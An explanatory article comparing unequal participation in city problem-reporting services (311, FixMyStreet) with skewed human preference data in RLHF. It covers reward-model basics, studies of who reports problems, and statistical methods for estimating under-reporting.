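# Whose feedback shapes the model: what unequal participation in civic reporting shows about skewed preference data in RLHF

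## What do a pothole report and a preference label have in common?

Civic reporting is the practice of telling a city about non-emergency problems, such as a pothole, a fallen tree or a flat without heating. In many American cities, residents do this through 311, a service they can reach by phone, website or app. In Britain, many use FixMyStreet, an independent website that the charity mySociety built in 2007. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models, the systems behind chat products such as ChatGPT. People judge a model's answers, and developers then train the model to produce answers that such people would rate highly.

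A pothole report and a preference label both supply information that would otherwise be missing, though technically they have almost nothing in common. A city cannot inspect every street every week, so it relies on residents to report problems. Garg (2025), in *Heterogeneous participation and allocation skews*, puts New York's intake at more than 3 million requests a year. Similarly, a developer who cannot write down a formula for a good answer relies on people to choose the better of two. In both cases, a fairly small number of people provide the information and a much larger number live with the results.

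Civic reports are also far easier to study than preference labels. New York publishes its service requests from 2010 onward as open data. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls preference data one of the most opaque parts of model training. He knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data and explained how they collected it.

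### From a report to a repair

NYC311's *About NYC 311* describes how New York handles service requests. A resident files a request, choosing from more than 500 types. NYC311 passes it directly to the responsible agency and gives the resident a tracking number. The agency may make a repair, carry out an inspection or issue a ticket. It then closes the request with a note on the outcome, and NYC311 sends the resident a satisfaction survey. The City of Philadelphia's *A look into the life of a Philly311 service request* (2021) describes much the same process, in which the resident receives an eight-digit case number.

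FixMyStreet is not part of government. A user types in a postcode, drops a pin on a map, describes the problem and confirms by email. The site uses the location and category to identify the responsible council, sends the report there and publishes it for neighbours to see. FixMyStreet's *Information for citizens* says the site has no control over whether or how councils respond.

City officials always have some discretion over how they handle a resident's report, and they can close a request without filling the pothole. The City of Houston's *Why Was My Service Request Closed?* lists completed work as one reason among several. Departments also close a request when an inspector cannot confirm the problem or finds it within tolerances, when someone else has already reported it, or when it belongs to an outside body such as the phone company. New York's records can be even vaguer. The New York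 City Council found that about 46% of the complaints the transport department handled in 2018, some 134,000, ended with an ambiguous description.

People file 311 reports on their own initiative, without being selected or asked, so a lack of reports is hard to interpret. A street without reports may be undamaged, or its residents may not report damage.

### From a judgment to a model

RLHF starts from a language model that can already answer questions to some extent, because developers have trained it on a lot of text and then on examples of good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented OpenAI's InstructGPT, which became the template for the steps that follow.

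Developers have the model write several answers to the same prompt, and people judge them. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor between four and nine answers to a prompt, asked for a ranking, and split it into pairs, which gave from six pairs for four answers to 36 for nine. Each pair carries a preference label, a record that a person judged one answer better than the other. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.

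The labels then have to become a score that a computer can work with. For this, developers fit a reward model: usually a language model that they have altered so that it outputs a single number for each answer. The usual way to connect scores with labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

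Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it. The sign $\succ$ means "a judge prefers the answer on the left", and $P$ is the probability of that, given the prompt. The reward model assigns answer $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable numbers. The constant $e$ is about 2.718.

Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A gap of zero means an even chance, a gap of one means that a judge picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of two means about 88%. Fitting adjusts $\theta$ so that these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The loss for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's actual choice. With a gap of two, the loss is 0.13 if the person picks the higher-scoring answer and 2.13 if they pick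 the other, so unexpected choices change the scores most.

The formula has no term for who is judging. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 73 choose the first. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is about one, whether the other 27 people made random errors or belong to a group that consistently prefers the second answer.

In the last step developers train the language model against the reward model. The language model answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. On its own this would reward any odd text that happens to score well, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point:

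$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The model in training gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and before this stage began it gave $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y \mid x)$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This is the classic recipe, but practice has changed since. Lambert describes RLHF in 2026 as one part of a longer training process that also includes tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some methods skip the separate reward model and learn directly from the pairs. AI systems now supply some of the preference labels, though nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how many. Lambert adds that those laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

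The human part comes from two different sources. The first is annotators, whom a developer or its vendor recruits, instructs and pays to judge answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, selecting people who did well on a screening test. They acknowledged that this procedure fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mainly these contractors and the researchers themselves.

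In-product feedback comes from ordinary users of a chat product, who leave a thumbs-up, a heart or an annoyed follow-up message. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can attach to messages from the company's chatbot (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). About one message in a thousand had one. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal in an update that April.

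A heart is not strictly a preference label, because the user has seen only one answer and has nothing to compare it with. Han and colleagues therefore had their reward model estimate the probability that an answer receives a heart, and counted every answer without one as a zero. A zero can come from someone who hated the answer, someone who liked it and moved on, or someone who never discovered the heart, so it is as ambiguous as a street with no pothole reports. Some products fall in between. Lambert shows a screen on which ChatGPT offered him two answers and asked which he preferred, the same question annotators are asked, though users like him are neither recruited nor paid to answer it.

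### Four links from access to outcome

*The Haves and the Have Nots* (Mellon, Peixoto and Sjoberg, 2022), a World Bank working paper on civic technology, divides the path from access to policy into four stages, and a skew might enter at any of them. The first is the digital divide, meaning unequal access to technology, skill with it and use of it to get results. The other three are the profile of the participants, the demands they make, and the resulting policy. Each stage has a rough counterpart in model training.

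| Link | Civic reporting | In-product feedback | Paid annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Residents who know of the service and can use it | People who use the chat product and notice its buttons | People whom a vendor can reach and who pass its tests |
| Who takes part | Residents who send a report | Users who react | Workers who take the job |
| What they ask for | Repairs of particular things in particular places | More answers like the ones they liked | Answers like the ones they ranked higher, under written instructions |
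| What results | A repair, an inspection or a closed request | A change in the model's behaviour | A change in the model's behaviour |

A skew at the top of such a table does not necessarily continue to the bottom. Mellon and colleagues looked at four kinds of civic platform and found that in each one the skew failed to carry over at some stage. There is always an intermediary between demand and outcome, such as a city department that handles pothole reports under its own rules or a developer who decides how much each kind of feedback counts in training a model. OpenAI says that the choice of reward signals and their relative weights shapes the behaviour that training produces. Evidence that raters are unusual is therefore not enough to show that the model is unusual too.

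The comparison is an analogy, and each part of it has to be tested. It looks strongest for in-product feedback, where users decide for themselves whether to respond, much as residents decide whether to report a pothole, and weak for annotators, because someone else chose them. A finding about 311 callers is at most a reason to look for the same pattern among raters.

### Three things that "unrepresentative" can mean

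People who call a set of reports or labels unrepresentative may mean that some groups contribute less than others, that a few individuals contribute most of the data, or that the contributors hold different views from everyone else. These problems often occur together, but they can also occur separately.

A hypothetical town has 1,000 residents, 500 north of the river and 500 south of it. In each half, 60% want the council to deal with potholes first and 40% want street lights first. Two hundred residents write in, and every message names one of the two.

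| What is uneven | Who writes | Messages per person | Share of messages for potholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 150 from the north, 50 from the south | One each | 60% |
| Volume | 100 from each half | Ten people send 81 each, the other 190 send one | 60% |
| Views | 100 from each half | One each | 20% |

In the row for groups, 60% of the writers from each half of town favour potholes, so the tally matches the town even though the north wrote three times as often. In the row for volume, the ten busiest people send 810 of the 1,000 messages, but the tally is still right because they come equally from both halves and split six to four, like everybody else. In the row for views, both halves write equally and nobody writes twice, but the tally overstates support for street lights because 80% of the 200 writers want them, compared with 30% of the 800 people who didn't write. The same table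 describes a set of preference data if raters replace residents, and short and long answers replace potholes and lights.

Only the gap in views makes the tally wrong here, but the other two can also do harm. Real pothole reports include an address, so a council that sends its crews where the reports come from will repair the roads in the north, even though the south wants exactly the same thing. A language model that everyone shares is more like an election, where, as Garg points out, people who don't vote still benefit if they agree with those who do. Uneven volume makes the tally sensitive to a few people. If one of the ten heavy writers has a change of heart, the result moves by eight percentage points, compared with a tenth of a point for anyone else. FixMyStreet similarly warns analysts of its data to consider what would happen to an area's figures if a single very active user moved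 house.

"Participation inequality" means that some groups take part more than others, or that some people send much more feedback than others. A "loud minority" is a narrower and more worrying case, where a small share of people send most of the feedback and also want or need something different from the rest.

American elections show that voters can differ from non-voters in income while holding similar opinions. *Who Votes Now?* (Leighley and Nagler, 2013) found that the rich had consistently voted more than the poor since 1972. Yet in 1980 the political scientists Raymond Wolfinger and Steven Rosenstone, using data from 1972, called voters "virtually a carbon copy" of the citizenry, because the opinions of voters and non-voters hardly differed on most issues. In its account of the debate, the think tank Demos holds that they were right at the time but that the two groups' opinions have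 since diverged. Detecting such a change required asking non-voters for their opinions, which turnout figures by income don't measure.

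## Which residents report problems to their city, and which stay silent?

Cities publish records of each problem and its location, but not of who reported it. To learn who reports, researchers compare the number of reports from each neighbourhood with census figures, or survey residents about whether they have used the service. The two methods often give different answers. Most neighbourhood comparisons find that poorer areas send fewer reports, while surveys of San Francisco residents found no such pattern.

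### Reasons to report, and reasons not to

Reporting a pothole is free and takes a few minutes, but it still draws on resources that some people have more of than others. *Beyond SES* (Brady, Verba and Schlozman, 1995) explains political participation by three resources: time, money and civic skills, meaning the ability to communicate and organise. (SES is socio-economic status, roughly a person's income, education and occupation.) People learn civic skills early in life, and later at work, in organisations, and in churches and synagogues. An office manager who writes to suppliers all day gets practice for complaining to the council that a night cleaner does not. In a later summary of their research, Schlozman, Verba and Brady add that the evidence does not support hopes that the internet would make political voice more equal.

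The three levels of the digital divide (access, skill and results) suggest why an app might not remove these differences. A FixMyStreet user needs a phone or computer, must find the right spot on a map and describe the problem in writing, and may then have to follow up if the council does nothing. Boston offers its 311 app in the city's 11 most spoken languages, yet *Digital Service Delivery for Stronger Communities* (Alper and Eisenson, 2025) reports that only 2.3% of respondents to a satisfaction survey in the app answered in a language other than English. The fairer comparison for that figure is the 15% of Bostonians whose English is limited, since many of the roughly 35% who speak another language at home are happy to answer in English.

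People also need to believe that reporting is safe and will make a difference. Alper interviewed residents, community organisers and city staff, and heard that some Bostonians think reporting a pothole could bring ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, to their street. Others had reported problems before, felt "burned" and saw no point in trying again.

Evidence from Baltimore suggests that fear of immigration enforcement discourages some residents from reporting problems. In *Are High-Immigrant Neighborhoods Disadvantaged in Seeking Local Government Services?*, Xie, McDowall and Houlihan tracked the city's 311 requests from 2014 to 2019. A higher concentration of immigrants was associated with fewer requests in Latino and Black neighbourhoods, but not in white and Asian ones. In Latino neighbourhoods, this association appeared mainly after 2017, when the federal government adopted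 hostile immigration policies. Those policies presumably did not affect the condition of the roads, so fear may explain the change, though other things may also have changed in those years.

Good experiences encourage people to keep reporting. *FixMyStreet Brussels*, by Pak, Chua and Vande Moere, cites earlier research which found that people whose first FixMyStreet report led to a repair were 54% more likely to report again. Alper and Eisenson mention academic studies in which photos of completed repairs raised later requests by 60%. If some neighbourhoods already get better service, their residents have more reason to keep reporting, and the gap between neighbourhoods can grow without anyone intending it.

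All these explanations predict that better-off people report more. An older idea predicts a peak in the middle. In 1986 the political scientist Rodney Hero drew together research on why people contact their local government, which Matthews, Parsons and colleagues (2022), in *Dog fouling and potholes*, summarise. Awareness that one can contact the government rises with socio-economic status, while the need to do so falls. The number of reports depends on both, as in three invented districts:

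| District | Problems | Chance that someone reports each one | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Middling | 60 | 40% | 24 |
| Rich | 20 | 70% | 14 |

The rich district has a fifth as many problems as the poor one but sends more reports. But reports need not peak in the middle. If the rich district had 50 problems, it would send 35 reports, and reports would rise with status all the way. Hero's account fits either pattern, so report counts alone can do little to confirm or refute it.

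A survey by the charity Keep Britain Tidy found more dog fouling in more deprived neighbourhoods in England, but reports of it on FixMyStreet peak in the middle of the deprivation scale and decline towards the deprived end. Matthews and colleagues found a similar peak for British FixMyStreet reports as a whole, although it disappeared when they discounted the heaviest users.

### Poorer districts send fewer reports

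Some of the clearest evidence comes from Houston. *Potholes, 311 reports, and a theory of heterogeneous resident demand* (Cook, Zuhlke and Saywitz, 2024) compares both potholes and 311 reports across the city's census tracts, the small areas that the US Census Bureau uses for its statistics. Residents sent significantly fewer reports from tracts with lower socio-economic status, more Black residents or more Hispanic residents, even though those tracts were more likely to have potholes, so better roads cannot explain the lower reporting.

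Complaints about crowding during the pandemic followed a similar pattern. *Measuring sensitivity to social distancing behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic* compared 311 complaints with observed crowding and found fewer complaints than expected from low-income and minority neighbourhoods. Median household income was on average $23,000 lower in the quarter of neighbourhoods slowest to complain than in the quickest quarter. Judging crowding is more subjective than spotting a pothole, so some of these residents may have minded it less. In New York too, richer neighbourhoods reported problems faster and more often, according to research described in *Scaling the Queue* (2026).

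The gap between richer and poorer census tracts in Boston is moderate. Residents sent about 42 requests per 100 people in 2023, not counting those filed by city employees. Alper and Eisenson found that each additional $1,000 of median income in a tract was associated with 0.20 more requests per 100 people. At that rate, a tract with a median income $50,000 higher would send about ten more requests per 100 people, roughly a quarter of the city average.

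They also found 0.26 more requests per 100 people for each additional percentage point of white residents. Income could account for most of that. Each additional point goes with about $1,100 more in median income, which would predict 0.22 more requests at the rate of 0.20 per $1,000. This rough calculation agrees with an earlier study of the same city, *Coproduction of Government Services and the New Information Technology* (Clark, Brudney and Jang, 2013), which analysed a year of Boston requests from 2010 and 2011. It found that poorer neighbourhoods used the service less, while a neighbourhood's racial make-up did little to predict its number of requests, although neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents used the web portal less.

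The Brussels study offers weaker evidence than its size suggests. Pak and colleagues compared the city's 145 districts using 30,041 reports that 3,511 users sent between February 2013 and June 2015. The map of reports has a gap in the north-west, in a crescent of poor districts that locals call the "disadvantaged croissant". One poor district, Weststation, produced 13 reports, while Sint-Pieter produced 988. Differences in participation by income and by the share of North African and sub-Saharan residents were statistically significant. But participation did not rise steadily with income, and the most active districts were not necessarily the wealthiest.

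Haachtse Steenweg, a mainly Turkish district, was also an exception. Its residents sent 261 reports, 26% more than the average. Pak and colleagues guess that Turkish residents are more comfortable online than other minorities. They also point out that the city had promoted the service largely through French and Dutch media, so people in other districts may have heard of it later.

The main difficulty is how Pak and colleagues measured participation. They divided each district's reports by its number of users per kilometre of street, to adjust for street length and for very active users. This means 100 reports from 100 people score a tenth as high as 100 reports from ten people on the same streets. A measure of how widely residents take part should score the first case higher. The formula also ignores how many people live in the district. The raw map may well show a real gap, but the tests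 add little evidence for it.

### Who the users are

Comparisons of districts cannot show the gender or age of the people reporting, so researchers have to ask them. Gibson, Cantijoch and Galandini (2014), in *The Third Sector and Online Citizen Empowerment*, studied people who used mySociety's websites in Britain. According to Matthews and colleagues' summary of the findings, 64.4% of FixMyStreet users were men and the users' mean age was 55. Only 2% belonged to an ethnic minority, compared with 14% of the British population. Pak and colleagues note, however, that people of different education levels were equally represented.

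Older users may have been more willing to answer the survey. The imbalance also seems to depend partly on who offers the service. Women make 28% of reports on FixMyStreet.com, but 42% where a council runs the same software as its own reporting system.

The imbalance between men and women matters because they tend to report different things. Matthews and colleagues cite research that found a rough division between problems people notice while driving and problems they notice on foot. If most reports come from one sex, the council will get a distorted list of what needs fixing, even if every neighbourhood is equally represented.

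### Most people report what is outside their door

The Boston Area Research Initiative's *The Urban Commons* presents research led by Daniel O'Brien that follows individual users in Boston over several years. Such records are rare in this field. The database holds 652,591 requests from March 2010 to the end of 2015, with an anonymous code for each of 170,886 users. About 50,000 people, or 8% of the population, use the system in a given year. Only half of those, or 4% of the population, report a problem in a public space, such as a broken street light.

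Most of these people report problems very close to home. The median distance between a user's home and the problem was 7.3 metres, and 82% of users never reported anything more than two blocks away (defined as 150 metres). A street whose own residents don't report problems therefore has few outsiders to report them instead. But in Britain, Matthews and colleagues found 10 to 14% more reports in areas with a railway station than in otherwise similar areas, which suggests that people also report problems along the routes they travel.

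O'Brien and his colleagues considered two explanations for why people report problems. One was a general civic disposition, in which case the people who vote and volunteer would also be the ones who call 311. The other was territoriality, a sense of ownership and responsibility for the place where one lives. They surveyed 682 people who had made at least one report in 2012, 489 by hotline and 193 through the city's app, and linked the answers to each person's reporting history and to public voting records.

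Concern for the neighbourhood was the only statistically significant predictor of whether someone had reported a public problem, with a coefficient of 1.33. The coefficients for the other predictors were 1.04 for civic activities, 1.21 for having voted and 0.96 for wanting to enforce social norms. These figures are not labelled in the slides, but they look like odds ratios, where 1 means no association.

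*How Citizen Attachment to Neighborhoods Helps to Improve Municipal Services* reports that people with a stronger civic disposition were more likely to report problems away from home, whether near work, on their commute or when visiting friends. But most reporting happens near home, so attachment to the neighbourhood matters more overall.

An experiment by O'Brien's team adds modest evidence for this. The team promoted 311 with messages about either the neighbourhood, such as "Clean up Eagle Hill!", or the city, such as "Clean up Boston!". O'Brien reports in *O'Brien Lecture II* that they compared areas in five sets of three, and in four of the sets, reports rose most in the area with the neighbourhood message. Chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided a little under 5% of the time.

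Everyone in the survey had already used 311. Their answers can explain why some users report public problems and others only private ones, but not why 92% of Bostonians do not use the service in a given year. Those residents may care less about their street, or they may care just as much but not know the number to call.

### What an app changes

The Boston Area Research Initiative estimates that users of Boston's reporting app make an average of 5.74 reports each, compared with 1.95 for people who use the traditional channels. App users' reports also extend further from home, to about 295 metres, while the estimate for the others is close to zero.

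People who chose the app already differed from those who didn't, expressing more concern for the community. Once the researchers took such attitudes into account, the threefold gap in reporting shrank to about one report. The app thus appears to attract keen reporters more than it makes people report more. Messages telling app users that the city had completed a repair did increase reporting for as long as 14 months, but they did not lead people to report problems further from home.

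It is unclear whether apps reach poorer residents. Clark and colleagues found that Boston neighbourhoods with more people in the two lowest income groups sent more requests by smartphone, and they hoped phones might bridge the digital divide. They also found that the app attracted college-age people. Students often have low incomes, so a student district can look poor in income data without being disadvantaged in the usual sense. Matthews and colleagues cite another Boston study, by Feigenbaum and Hall, that found higher-income areas more likely to use the app.

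Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems* reports that after a redesigned Boston app launched in 2015, requests rose by 234.5% in Jamaica Plain, a neighbourhood that is younger and better educated than the city as a whole, and by 82.3% citywide. Quality-of-life complaints there grew sevenfold, from 6,363 to 44,737. The article attributes the difference to demographics, but one neighbourhood is weak evidence for that.

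More participation doesn't necessarily mean more equal participation either. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) examined who speaks at local government meetings in many American cities. Richer cities had more speakers per head. In cities with more speakers, women's share of speakers was closer to their share of the population, but white residents were over-represented by about as much as elsewhere. Speaking at a meeting takes far more effort than reporting a problem on a phone, so the result may not carry over to 311. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that collecting more reports, or more thumbs-ups in a chat product, will make the feedback more representative.

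### Why surveys and district counts can disagree

The main contrary evidence comes from San Francisco. In *Citizen Representation in City Government-Driven Crowdsourcing*, Clark and Brudney (2019) used resident surveys from 2011, 2013 and 2015 and found no systematic bias in 311 use across a range of socio-economic indicators. They also saw signs that use rose as the city responded better, and that this drew in a more diverse group. The same two researchers had earlier found the income gap in Boston.

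San Francisco may simply be different from Boston and Houston. But a survey and a district count could disagree even within one city.

A survey that asks who has used 311 counts people, while a city's database counts reports. For example, two districts might each have 80 users. In the first, everyone reports once, which makes 80 reports. In the second, 75 people report once and five report 40 times each, which makes 275. A survey would show equal use, but the database would show more than three times as many reports from the second district. In Brussels, 67% of users reported only once, while the most active user sent 1,564 reports. Developers who collect thumbs-ups also have to choose whether to count users or clicks.

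White and Trump (2017), in *What 311 Calls (Cannot) Tell Us about Political Engagement*, compared 311 calls from New York neighbourhoods between 2010 and 2014 with other kinds of participation. Call rates had almost no relation to voter turnout or to the share of households returning their census forms, but they were higher where more people gave money to politicians. One explanation is that calling 311 may take more resources than it seems to. Another is that people can call or donate as often as they like but vote only once in an election, so a few very active people can raise a neighbourhood's rate. White and Trump find the second explanation plausible but had no data on individuals to test it.

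Patterns across districts may also not hold for individual residents. A richer district may have more reports even if richer people are no more likely to report, for instance because commuters report problems near their offices. Pak and colleagues suspected that commuters were doing this in Europawijk, the district around the European institutions in Brussels, which had almost twice the average number of reports despite a very low official income. In Boston, Alper and Eisenson found that neighbourhoods with more 311 requests also had much higher voter turnout, but in O'Brien's survey of individual users, voting did not significantly predict who reported public problems. These two findings are compatible because another feature of a neighbourhood, such as how long people have lived there, could raise both turnout and reporting.

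Surveys also have weaknesses. Residents who never contact the city may not answer its surveys either. And because 311 takes questions about benefits as well as reports of potholes, two people who say they use it may use it for different purposes.

The most important difference concerns need, or how many problems residents encounter. Suppose poorer and richer residents each send two reports a year, but the poorer ones encounter ten problems and the richer ones four. A survey would find that both groups report equally often, even though richer residents report half of the problems they see and poorer residents report a fifth. San Francisco's surveys can therefore accurately measure who uses 311 without showing that every group reports the same share of the problems it sees.

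## How can a lack of reports be told apart from a lack of problems?

A district with few reports may have few problems or few people who report them. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Both explanations predict the same data, so collecting more of that data doesn't help to choose between them.

Suppose a city receives reports of roughly 860 different fallen branches from each of two districts in a year. In the first district, 1,000 branches fell and residents reported 86% of them. In the second, 2,200 fell and residents reported 39%. The city's records look the same for both districts, though the second had more than twice as many fallen branches.

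Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that counts of reported incidents leave this question open. In the simple case where every incident lasts $T$ days, their formula becomes

$$\Lambda' = \Lambda\left(1 - e^{-\lambda T}\right)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the number of incidents that occur per day, and $\lambda$ is the reporting rate, the average number of reports per day about an existing incident. The term $e^{-\lambda T}$ is the share of incidents that nobody reports. The city sees only $\Lambda'$, the number of incidents per day that someone reports, and many pairs of $\Lambda$ and $\lambda$ give the same $\Lambda'$.

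Reports of harm present the same problem as reports of potholes and trees. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) notes that researchers can work out the true rate of harm from reports only if they know, or assume, how often people report when they have been harmed and when they have not. Researchers therefore need more than the counts, and have tried using inspections, assumptions about where problems are likely, and repeated reports of the same incident.

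### Sending inspectors

The most direct way to tell a lack of reports from a lack of problems is to measure conditions without relying on residents. The Houston pothole study did this, and Liu and colleagues mention a similar comparison with street inspections in Kansas City.

The largest attempt, *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025), combined 9.6 million resident reports with 1.04 million government inspections in New York from 2021 to 2023. An inspection is an independent check only if no resident prompted it. Street ratings meet this condition, because the city rates every street about once a year. Rat inspections were harder to classify, because inspectors go block by block on a schedule but also respond to complaints, and the records do not separate the two. To filter out inspections prompted by complaints, the researchers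 kept an inspection only if many other buildings in the same census tract had one that week.

They then trained a model to predict both the conditions in each tract and how the chance of a report depends on those conditions and the residents. Its predictions correlated at 0.53 with later inspection ratings, compared with 0.10 for a version trained on reports alone. Where conditions were equally bad, residents reported more often in tracts that were richer, more densely populated, older or whiter, or that had more graduates.

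Most of the improvement came from the inspections. Among the five problem types with inspection data, reports were almost useless as a guide to conditions for all but rats. The city data covers 139 problem types, and for the other 134 the model uses the average reporting pattern of those five. Nobody can check whether that pattern holds for noise, for example, until someone measures the noise.

An outside measure can also depend on the reports it is meant to check. In *Equity in 311 Reporting*, Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017) used building characteristics to predict which New York apartment buildings would receive a violation for inadequate heating or hot water, and compared the predictions with complaints. They classed 19,317 buildings, 13.8% of the total, as under-reporting because they predicted a violation but found no complaint. But housing inspectors mostly visit after a complaint,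 so a building whose tenants never complain rarely receives a violation, and the records used to train the model already contained this bias.

The model was also only 75% accurate. If that figure applies to all of the roughly 140,000 buildings, it misclassified about 35,000 of them, so many of the 19,317 silent buildings may have had working boilers.

### Inferring cold flats from the building

Other researchers use a latent-variable model, a statistical model that infers something nobody observed, here whether a problem existed, from what people did observe. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) applies one to street flooding in New York after Hurricane Ida in 2021. Floods spread across boundaries, so a tract with no reports probably flooded if there were reports from all the tracts around it. Using only reports from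 about the first four hours, the model was better than models that ignored under-reporting at predicting which tracts later reports would come from.

A boiler failure does not spread to the building next door, so Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, instead used the building itself to estimate where heating had failed. They analysed 1.6 million heating and hot-water complaints from New York buildings with at least two flats, covering eight winters from October 2010 to May 2018.

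Their model has two parts. The first estimates the chance that a building has a heating problem during a winter from its physical features, such as age, depth and whether it has a basement. The second estimates the chance that any one flat calls 311 about an existing problem, using features of the neighbourhood such as age, language and rent. If $q$ is the chance of a problem, $p$ the chance that one flat calls about it and $u$ the number of flats, then the chance that a silent building had a problem is

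$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{no call}) = \frac{q(1-p)^u}{q(1-p)^u + (1-q)}$$

The numerator is the chance that the building had a problem and nobody in any flat reported it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that there was no problem.

For a building and neighbourhood with average features, the fitted model implies a $q$ of about 18% and a $p$ of about 8%. If such a building has five flats and nobody calls, there is still about a 13% chance that the heating failed. With 50 flats the chance is well under 1%, because if the heating had failed, at least one of the 50 would almost certainly have called.

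Nobody knows $q$ and $p$ in advance, so Boxer and colleagues started with a guess. They used it to calculate the chance of a hidden problem in each building with no reports, used those chances to improve the estimates of $q$ and $p$, and repeated both steps until the estimates stabilized.

The model picked out one small area of Staten Island with three large buildings. Their 265 flats are all reserved for elderly people. The buildings' physical features suggested frequent heating problems, but residents made only 12 calls in eight winters.

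Boxer and colleagues ran a second check, on buildings where at least one person had called. They grouped buildings of similar size whose problems had lasted about as long, and looked for those with unusually few calls per flat per day. Both methods linked under-reporting to neighbourhoods with more elderly people, more households with children and more speakers of Asian languages with limited English. The results differed for neighbourhoods with more Spanish speakers with limited English, which seemed more likely to report in the first analysis and less likely in the second.

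The second check also has a weakness, because the researchers measured a problem's duration from the first call. If tenants go without heat for two weeks before anyone calls, those two weeks don't count.

Both analyses assume that every complaint reflects a real problem. The first also assumes that flats decide independently whether to call, although neighbours with the same broken boiler may well talk to each other and leave the call to one person. Its most important assumption is that physical features affect whether the heating fails, while neighbourhood features affect only whether people call. This assumption is wrong if landlords in a neighbourhood often neglect their buildings. The heating will then fail more often than the buildings' age and depth suggest, and because of the extra calls, the model's estimate of people's willingness to complain will be too high.

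### Counting duplicate reports

Several people often report the same incident. Liu and colleagues use these duplicate reports, which a simple count of incidents discards, to avoid having to predict where problems occur. The first report shows that the incident exists. After that, each further report, and each day without one, is evidence about how readily people report it.

Their method has four steps:

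1. Group all reports about the same incident.
2. Start the clock at the first report, but do not count that report.
3. Stop the clock when the city inspects the incident or orders the work, or after 100 days at most.
4. Divide the number of later reports by the total time on all the clocks.

In symbols, the estimate is

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\sum_i \tilde{M}_i}{\sum_i (e_i - s_i)}$$

where $\tilde{M}_i$ is the number of later reports about incident $i$, and $s_i$ and $e_i$ are the times when its clock starts and stops. If people report at a steady rate $\lambda$, the average wait for the first report is $1/\lambda$ days.

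Suppose the city has 400 incident-days of observation in each of the two districts with the fallen branches, for example 40 branches watched for ten days each. The city receives 40 later reports from the first district and ten from the second.

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Later reports | 40 | 10 |
| Incident-days | 400 | 400 |
| Reporting rate per day | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Average wait for a first report | 10 days | 40 days |
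| Never reported, if a branch lies for 20 days | 14% | 61% |

The last row uses $e^{-\lambda T}$, which gives $e^{-2}$ for the first district and $e^{-0.5}$ for the second. The value of $T$, 20 days, cannot be estimated from duplicates, because the city cannot see how long an unreported branch lay in the road before a neighbour dragged it away. Duplicates can therefore show how slowly people report, but estimating how many incidents the city missed also requires an assumption about how long incidents last.

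The estimate depends heavily on the rule for stopping the clock. The clock may stop because the city has received many reports, but it must not be set to stop at the last report, since that leaves out the silence that follows and makes people seem far more eager to report than they are. In a simulation with a true rate of two reports a day, the correct rule gave estimates between 2.01 and 2.04, while stopping at the last report gave about nine. Counting reported incidents per day was also misleading, because the result rose from 1.2 to 6.0 as incidents became more common, although reporting behaviour never changed.

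The method also assumes that people report independently and at a steady rate. One resident who calls five times would look like five witnesses, so the researchers used anonymised caller details from the New York parks department to remove most repeat calls. The method also needs the city to record which reports concern the same incident. In New York, unlike in Chicago, the parks department did this only for incidents it inspected, so the researchers had to drop the 37% of requests that led to no inspection.

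### Slow and fast neighbourhoods

The New York data contained 223,416 requests about street trees from June 2017 to June 2020, which yielded 81,638 usable incidents. People reported hazards about 3.3 times as fast as illegal damage to trees. The estimated average wait for a report of the most dangerous hazards was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. For roots that damage pavements or sewers, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Reporting rates for similar incidents differed by up to three times between census tracts.

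Reporting was faster in tracts with higher incomes, denser populations, more graduates and more white residents, and slower in those with more Black residents. These links are much weaker than the threefold gap. A tract one standard deviation above the average in its share of white residents had a reporting rate about 6% higher, and for income the figure was about 5%. The link with graduates reversed when the researchers included income and other characteristics in the same analysis, so it may have reflected income rather than education.

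Tracts with more reported incidents per tree had slightly lower estimated reporting rates. The usual measure might have led earlier researchers to the opposite conclusion, that residents of these tracts were keener to report problems.

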